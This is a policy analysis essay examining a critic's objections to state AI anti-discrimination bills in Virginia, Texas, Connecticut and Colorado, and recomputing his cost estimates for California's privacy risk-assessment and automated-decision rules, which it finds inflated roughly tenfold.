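Rinehart complained that Virginia's bill had "wobbly language," including "consequential decisions," "substantial factors" and "high-risk," which courts would have to define. The bill did define these terms, but a definition that depends on "meaningful" human consideration leaves much open to dispute. Colorado's experience supports him. According to Ball, a state task force spent most of a year on the 2024 act and still reported "firm disagreement" over what a substantial factor should be.

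Vague terms can also hurt the people a law should protect. New York City's hiring law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. EPIC cites a study of 391 employers there, in which researchers found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. They partly blamed definitions that let each company decide whether the law applied to it. EPIC recommended a broader definition, while Rinehart wanted no bill at all.

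Rinehart found the Texas bill more confusing than Virginia's. By his account, it would have imposed duties on developers, distributors and deployers of any size, and he thought it was the first state bill to require distributors to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. He considered this unnecessary because companies in finance, housing and education already had to obey anti-discrimination laws. Those laws clearly bind lenders and landlords, but it is less certain whether they bind a firm that only supplies the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2024 let a claim against a hiring-software vendor go ahead on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. But in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) still list uncertain vendor liability among plaintiffs' difficulties.

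Rinehart relied on a passage by Ball for his objection to the paperwork. Developers would have had to write reports on high-risk systems, deployers would have had to write an assessment of each use, and both would have had to write a risk policy. A "substantial modification" of the model would have required updates. Developers change the leading language models almost monthly, so Ball expected firms to be "writing and updating these compliance documents constantly." Rinehart commented, "Kafka would be proud." Ball's prediction holds only if a routine model update counts as substantial. Connecticut's 2025 bill defined substantial modifications more narrowly than its predecessor, so Texas could have dealt with much of this objection by redrafting its definition.

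His last objection was to a proposed Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, which would have issued binding rules on "ethical" AI development and deployment. He thought this gave unelected officials "carte blanche to define ethics in AI." This was probably his best point about the bill, because discrimination has decades of case law behind it, but almost nothing would have held the council to a particular meaning of "ethical."

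### Using the law that exists

Rinehart's three principles for legislators were to address actual harms rather than "theoretical boogeymen," to use existing legal frameworks and fill any gaps in them, and not to hand the hard work of legislating to a new agency. For Virginia, he endorsed Adam Thierer's preference for two smaller bills, one creating state programs against AI fraud and abuse and the other requiring a conspicuous label on AI-generated content. The labeling bill fits his principles poorly, since it would have applied to every generative system whether or not it had harmed anyone.

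Existing law also has some of the faults he found in the new bills. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on which he relies heavily, is run by unelected officials who enforce a ban on "unfair" practices, a word at least as vague as "consequential." He praised the common law for adapting, but it adapts by letting courts define broad terms case by case, which he didn't want them to do in Virginia. He could answer that courts have already largely defined the older terms. That is an advantage, but a smaller one when nobody has yet applied those terms to a technology like this.

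His claim that the system "is working" therefore depends on the cases. He says the Justice Department's win over Meta and the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid "confirmed that AI systems would be subject to anti-discrimination law," but neither case quite confirmed that.

The government sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed housing ads for majority-Black zip codes to Black users and ads for majority-white zip codes to white users. The government alleged that this was intentional discrimination. Meta settled, paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a second system to rebalance the audience for each ad. The government used a 1968 law to change how Meta's ad software worked, which is good evidence for Rinehart.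 But because Meta settled, no court decided whether the algorithms broke the law, and the case set no precedent.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, which the company settled in December 2023, was based on unfairness rather than discrimination. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC alleged that the chain had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, and that the system had wrongly flagged customers, more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods. The racial disparity made the injury worse but was not the legal test. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to assess and monitor any similar system it used afterwards. Those terms closely resemble the duties in the state bills, but they applied to only one firm and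 only after the harm.

The Massachusetts attorney general's advisory of April 2024, Rinehart's model for clarifying the law, established the least. It warned companies that, in the office's view, the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI, but it created no new law and did not bind courts.

Employment law offers him better examples. Kim and Eisler describe a $365,000 settlement between the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. In May 2025, the court in the Workday case preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action and treated the vendor's recommendation system as one "unified policy." The ruling was procedural and did not find discrimination, but it shows that an old statute can apply to a modern screening tool.

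### Bias that nobody sees

Supporters of the bills reply that cases like these are rare because victims seldom know they have grounds to sue. EPIC told Connecticut's legislators that residents had "no way to know" whether a company was using AI to decide about their jobs, homes or loans. Even those who found out had no right to learn how the system worked or how far the company had relied on it. Supporters therefore wanted duties that apply before harm occurs. Few people get as many clues as Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in the Workday case, who had applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time, often outside business hours and once in less than an hour.

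Ball disagreed. He thought firms often discover bias in testing, and that existing law can deal with any bias they find after deployment. He did not think the remaining harm justified the cost of the bills. But a firm that finds bias in its own tool has little reason to tell the people it rejected.

EPIC complained that SB 2 was weaker than existing civil rights law, because the bill required only reasonable care where older laws simply prohibit discrimination, and because its presumption in favor of compliant firms might confuse courts applying those laws. Despite their different positions on the bill, Rinehart and EPIC both thought the older laws were strong. They disagreed about whether anyone could use those laws without new disclosures.

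The federal government then made some of those laws harder to use. In April 2025, less than three months after Rinehart's article, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to reconsider pending cases that relied on it. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) report in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule for recipients of federal funds in December 2025. They also report that in June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidance on disparate impact was unconstitutional and that federal credit law creates no disparate-impact liability.

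These opinions do not bind courts. Job applicants can still sue under the 1991 statute, and states can also act. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general obtained a $2.5 million settlement from Earnest, a student lender, partly over claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. But Rinehart had pointed to federal enforcement as proof that the system worked. As federal agencies withdraw, enforcement depends more on state officials and on private plaintiffs, who have the most trouble seeing what a tool has done.

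Legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine would work even if everyone enforced it. The plaintiff must first tie the unequal effect to a particular hiring practice, and the employer must then defend that practice as job-related. If the defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Kim and Eisler argue that courts can settle these questions more easily for an algorithm than for a human manager. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so its statistics are cleaner. Anyone with access can run it again with one input removed and measure the difference. It is also a single identifiable practice, whereas the plaintiffs in a 2011 case against Walmart lost because they were challenging the separate judgments of thousands of managers.

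Banks and colleagues are more pessimistic. A lending model that is never given applicants' race can still reproduce it from where they shop, bank and live. Those data may also predict default quite accurately, which would let the lender defend the model as necessary. The Harvard chapter raises the same problem for hiring. A model usually can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and the doctrine gives courts little help in choosing among them. Banks and colleagues also worry that if an employer finds that its tool favors white applicants and retrains it to narrow the gap, the retraining itself might be unlawful under the Supreme Court's recent reasoning.

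Kim and Eisler make the better case about proof, since a tool's results are easier to test than a manager's hunches, while Banks and colleagues are more convincing about what happens once a disparity has been proved. Proof matters more to Rinehart's argument, which Kim and Eisler only partly support. They think existing law is sound but "starved of information," because applicants rarely know which algorithm screened them and never see its results for everyone else. They would allow testers to submit fictitious applications, require firms to report outcomes by race and sex, and let regulators audit aggregate results. The last two would be new duties that apply before anyone has proved harm. Colorado's 2024 act was a small step toward such duties, since it would have let the state's attorney general demand a company's assessments without suspecting a violation.

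### What the three states did

Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed Virginia's HB 2094 on 24 March 2025. In the veto statement, which R Street quotes, he wrote that the bill's "rigid framework" put an especially heavy burden on small firms and startups without large legal departments. His objection had merit because the bill, though milder than Colorado's in most respects, left out Colorado's partial exemption for small deployers.

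Ten days before the veto, Capriglione introduced a new version of the Texas bill, House Bill 149, which became law that June and took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. It does not impose a general duty of care on private firms or require them to conduct impact assessments, and its council cannot issue binding rules. The new version met nearly all of Rinehart's objections to the first draft, as well as his complaint that Colorado ignored intent. It also gives little help to applicants harmed by a tool that nobody meant to be biased. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found in *The State of State AI* that state lawmakers generally made the same shift in 2025, away from sweeping frameworks and toward narrower laws.

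Connecticut took the longest. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* reports that in 2025, hours before a late-night vote, Maroney removed the sections on algorithmic discrimination from SB 2, hoping to win over Republicans and Lamont. The House did not pass the bill. In May 2026, Lamont signed a different bill, Senate Bill 5, which he had written with Maroney and the attorney general. Lamont had earlier not wanted to go first, but in the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), he said it was "time for the states to take action," referring mainly to social media.

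The act covers many subjects, from chatbots for minors to whistleblowers at AI companies, but its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, note that the act requires no risk assessments, gives no right to appeal and never uses the term "algorithmic discrimination." Employers must notify applicants beforehand about tools deployed from October 2027. If a tool was a substantial factor in a rejection, the employer must also explain the main reasons and let the applicant correct wrong data. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

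Connecticut also amended its existing discrimination statutes, which is close to what Rinehart had recommended. Since 1 October 2026, an employer cannot cite its use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave*. Courts and the state's human rights commission may also consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how well it did so, and how it responded to the results. BABL AI, a company that sells bias audits, claims that a lack of testing also counts against an employer. This is less certain than the company suggests, because the wording it quotes from California's rules mentions "the lack of evidence" but the Connecticut wording does not.

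A rejected applicant in Connecticut will therefore learn from the notices that a tool was involved and roughly why it counted against them, which removes the first of the two obstacles that Kim and Eisler describe. To find out how the tool scored other applicants, they will still have to sue or persuade the state to investigate.

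## California: what impact assessments might cost

In his articles on Colorado, Virginia and Texas, Rinehart complained about paperwork without estimating its cost. He tried to estimate it in his March 2025 AEI study, using California because it had official figures. California law requires an economic assessment of any regulation with an impact above $50 million, and the California Privacy Protection Agency had commissioned one for rules it was proposing under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The rules would make companies write a risk assessment before using personal data in certain risky ways, and would let people opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

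Colorado's act and a Connecticut proposal had similar provisions, so Rinehart called California's figures "a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost in other settings." He wrongly attributed California's rules to three bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, and he wrote as if the rules were already in force. They came from a 2020 ballot measure and were still proposals when he wrote.

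### The official estimate

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the CCPA covered 52,326 California businesses. They did not know how many would have to write risk assessments, so they calculated costs for 25, 50 and 100 percent of them. After talking to people in industry, they assumed each firm would need 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, the average of the wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), that comes to $6,768 per firm.

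| Share of firms covered | Firms | First-year cost of risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

The average of the three is $207 million. They assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent of that, or $31 to $62 million.

For the ADMT rules, the economists assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day for 60 working days on notices, opt-outs and requests for information. They based these hours mostly on their own judgment. At $91.14 an hour, the 240 to 360 hours would cost each firm $21,874 to $32,810. The average cost across the scenarios was $835 million in the first year and $125 to $250 million a year afterwards.

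The 120 hours cover only the work that existing law did not already require, which Behnke and colleagues took to be mainly organizing and recording information. They wrote that a whole risk assessment typically takes several employees months.

### Rinehart's changes

Rinehart disliked the averaging of the three scenarios because he thought that if a rule applies to every business, the main estimate should assume that every business complies. He was right about risk assessments, because Behnke and colleagues themselves expected nearly all CCPA firms to meet at least one of the conditions that trigger an assessment. His argument is much weaker for ADMT, since those rules would have applied only to firms that used or trained the technology in specified ways.

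He also pointed out that many small firms would hire outsiders. A website that collects contract rates listed cybersecurity consultants at $148 an hour and front-end engineers at $395, which would raise the first-year cost of a risk assessment to $17,760. He treated this as the extreme case and preferred an estimate in which all 52,326 firms comply at the official wages.

Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a critique written for the California Chamber of Commerce, give other reasons to think the official figures are too low. They point out that the wages leave out benefits and payroll taxes, which with overtime add 30 percent or more. The count of firms leaves out companies with no physical presence in California. The estimate also omits most of the running costs of opt-outs, such as keeping a non-automated process available for everyone who asks.

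The count of California firms is probably too high. Behnke and colleagues assumed that every small firm in certain industries handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households. If no firm with fewer than five employees handles that much, the number of small firms covered falls from about 27,000 to 5,541.

### The ten-year totals

Rinehart then added up ten years of costs and discounted them at 2 percent a year, a standard way of expressing future costs as a single sum today. His totals are about ten times too high.

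The official cost figures for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 to $62 million in each of the next nine, for an undiscounted total of about $485 to $765 million. Discounting can only reduce that total, and at 2 percent it falls to $450 to $700 million. Rinehart reported $4 to $7 billion. Even if firms paid the full first-year cost every year for ten years, the total would be only $2.1 billion.

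The table compares his totals with the correct results of the same calculation, in billions of dollars. The ranges come from assuming that each later year costs either 15 or 30 percent as much as the first.

| Case | Rinehart | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, average of the scenarios | 4.4–7.0 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Risk assessments, all firms at official wages | 7.6–12.0 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Risk assessments, all firms at consultants' rates, upper figure | 32 | 3.1 |
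| ADMT, average of the scenarios | 18–28 | 1.8–2.8 |
| ADMT, all firms at official wages | 31–49 | 3.1–4.8 |
| ADMT, all firms at engineers' rates, upper figure | 210 | 21 |

He seems to have multiplied a ten-year total by a factor meant for annual costs, which counts the decade about nine times. At a 2 percent discount rate, a dollar a year for ten years, starting now, is worth $9.16 today, so multiplying an annual cost by 9.16 gives the present value of ten years of that cost. Multiplying the ten-year total of $485 to $765 million by 9.16 gives $4.4 to $7.0 billion, exactly the range he reported. The same mistake reproduces every other total in the table.

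A figure in the official report should have alerted Rinehart to a problem with his totals. He correctly wrote that the economists had not estimated the rules' total cost in current dollars. But he quoted at length from a paragraph on first-year costs, and the sentence just before his quotation gives the average cost of the whole package as $1.0 billion a year over ten years, or about $10 billion in all. His totals for the two smaller parts come to at least $22 billion, even though they leave out cybersecurity audits, which account for more than half of the package's first-year cost.

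He does not appear to have corrected the error. A copy of the study on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, has the same totals.

Rinehart's preferred case, correctly calculated, comes to about $4 to $6 billion for both sets of rules, or $74,000 to $115,000 per firm over ten years. His published totals imply $0.7 to $1.2 million per firm. A company with 200 employees would notice the smaller expense but could probably afford it, and might well give up the software if it faced the larger one.

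### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart suspected that the official estimate of hours was too low, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed.

| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
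| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 (with Grok) | 150–240 (with Claude) |
| ADMT, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| ADMT, each later year | 36–108 | 40–150 | Well above official | Well above official |

The official estimate for a proposed federal rule on reporting by developers of advanced AI was 333 hours per company. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

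Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs," but ChatGPT's first-year estimates do not fit that description. Its range for ADMT was mostly below the official range, its range for risk assessments included the official figure, and its estimate for the federal rule was below the official one. For later years, all three models' estimates were higher than California's. Higher costs in those years are plausible because Behnke and colleagues admitted they could not reliably estimate how often firms would change their use of data and need a new assessment.

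Rinehart also said that the estimates from Claude and Grok for the total cost of risk assessments were ten times the official figure. But the models' estimates were based on all firms complying, while the official figure was an average of the three scenarios. For the same number of firms, the models' estimates are about six times the official one.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the numbers measuring different things. The official estimate of 120 hours excludes work that firms must already do under other laws. Someone asked how long it takes to comply would naturally count all the work, so a model playing that person may have estimated the total. If so, 400 hours for the full assessment and 120 for the additional work could both be right.

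Role-play can produce a useful list of tasks that an official estimate has missed, but someone has to compare the answers with records from real firms to learn how long those tasks take. In the research that inspired Rinehart, Park and colleagues gave models interviews with 1,052 people and tested how well the models reproduced those people's attitudes and behavior. Rinehart had no interviews with compliance officers and no similar test. He could have sought both, since many companies already write similar assessments under European law or Colorado's privacy act.

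Rinehart acknowledged much of this, calling all the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a "gut check." He was also right that official paperwork estimates are often poor, though his evidence does not show that they are usually too low. A federal review he cited found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Six months later, in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) repeated the exercise for a California bill on automated decisions. He now described the models' first-year figures in the March study as "usually close" to the official ones. For the new bill, four models' ten-year totals ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm. The highest first-year estimate was $132,000, and paying twice that every year for ten years would come to only $2.6 million, so the earlier mistake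 apparently carried over.

Estimates in human hours may also go out of date quickly. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. If so, a model's forecast of 500 hours of staff time could become obsolete because AI would be doing the work.

### A lower bound for Colorado?

The lower bound is almost certainly wrong as a claim about the whole state. Colorado has about 15 percent of California's population. If it also had 15 percent as many covered firms, each would have had to spend nearly seven times as much as a Californian firm for the state totals to match. Colorado's act would probably also have covered a smaller share of firms, because it required assessments only for high-risk AI systems and exempted many small deployers, while California's proposal required them from companies that merely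 sold personal data or handled sensitive data.

The claim is more plausible for a single firm. The Denver company with the résumé tool would have had to run a risk management program, repeat its assessment every year and hear appeals, and California's 120 hours include none of that work. But the company might have reused assessments it wrote under Colorado's privacy act. Behnke and colleagues expected both that act and the Colorado AI Act to make compliance with California's rules cheaper. Adding up each state's estimates would therefore count some work twice, although Colorado removed part of that overlap when it repealed its assessment requirement in 2026.

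### The final rules

California narrowed its rules soon after Rinehart's study. The agency published the changes in May 2025 and adopted the revised rules on July 24. Future of Privacy Forum (2025) summarizes the main duties. Firms that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must notify people beforehand, let them opt out and answer requests for information. Firms whose use of data poses a significant privacy risk must assess that risk before they start, send the agency information about their assessments and hand over the full reports on demand.

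The final ADMT rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a résumé score that a manager really considers may fall outside them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that these rules cover 5,233 firms, a tenth of the number Rinehart had assumed. The agency also cut the estimated hours for a risk assessment by 10 percent.

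Its ten-year estimate for the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, partly because it changed its assumption about how much security work firms already do. Risk assessments account for $621 million of the new total and ADMT for $448 million. The ADMT figure is about $86,000 per affected firm, well within the range calculated from the 2024 hours, so the estimated statewide cost of those rules fell mainly because fewer firms have to follow them.

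Some apparent evidence of actual costs repeats the agency's forecast. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce calls the burden on small businesses "measurable" and puts it at nearly $16,000 a year. That matches the agency's projection of $15,831 for the whole package, including the cybersecurity audits. Real figures may take time to appear. The ADMT duties start on January 1, 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*. Alston & Bird (2026) note that firms have until the end of 2027 to assess uses of data that began before 2026, and that the first submissions to the agency are due in April 2028.

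### What assessments might be worth

Rinehart counted only costs and granted that they might be justified. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* defends the rules on the grounds that companies have used personal data on a large scale and out of sight, while consumers had little control and were harmed. A risk assessment makes a firm consider possible harms and safeguards before it starts, when changing its plans is cheapest. It also leaves a record that a regulator can request.

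The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated the package's benefits at $282 billion over ten years, but this figure doesn't help in judging assessments of hiring tools. It includes only the cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid, and the agency acknowledges in its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* that it lacks information on how much of the benefit comes from audits and how much from risk assessments.

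Behnke and colleagues also made a serious error in the original forecast of cybercrime. They divided the total growth in losses by the number of years and then compounded the result. If losses triple in ten years, that method gives growth of 20 percent a year, which would multiply losses by about six over the decade. Genest and Williams recalculated the losses of California businesses in 2036 and got $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion. The official benefits were therefore inflated by roughly as much as Rinehart's costs. The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method but asked why the rules should eventually raise investment across the state by nearly 36 percent. The agency later raised its estimate of the benefits above its earlier $186 billion.

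Genest and Williams also found a deeper inconsistency in the official report. To keep its cost estimate low, the report assumed that firms already weigh harms against benefits, as existing law requires, so assessments would hardly change what they do. Yet it credited assessments and audits with large savings. Assessments that only record what firms already do would be cheap but prevent little harm. To prevent more, they would have to make firms drop harmful uses of data, which would cost more than the paperwork alone.

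On discrimination, the final rules lean toward the cheaper kind of assessment. The agency dropped a requirement that firms identify how they had evaluated their ADMT for accuracy and discrimination, and now tells them only that they may consider such safeguards. Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, made discrimination the main subject of the assessment.

Nobody has a good estimate of the benefits, so it is more useful to ask how large they would have to be to cover the costs. At official wages and hours, a risk assessment costs a firm about $15,000 to $23,000 over ten years. If the $365,000 iTutorGroup settlement is a rough measure of the harm from one biased hiring tool, assessments would pay for themselves by preventing one such case for every 16 to 25 firms. Using Claude's and Grok's estimates of the hours, they would have to prevent one for every three or four firms, which is a lot to expect.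 Whether assessments are worth the cost depends on how often they lead firms to find and fix biased tools, which neither Rinehart nor the agency estimated.
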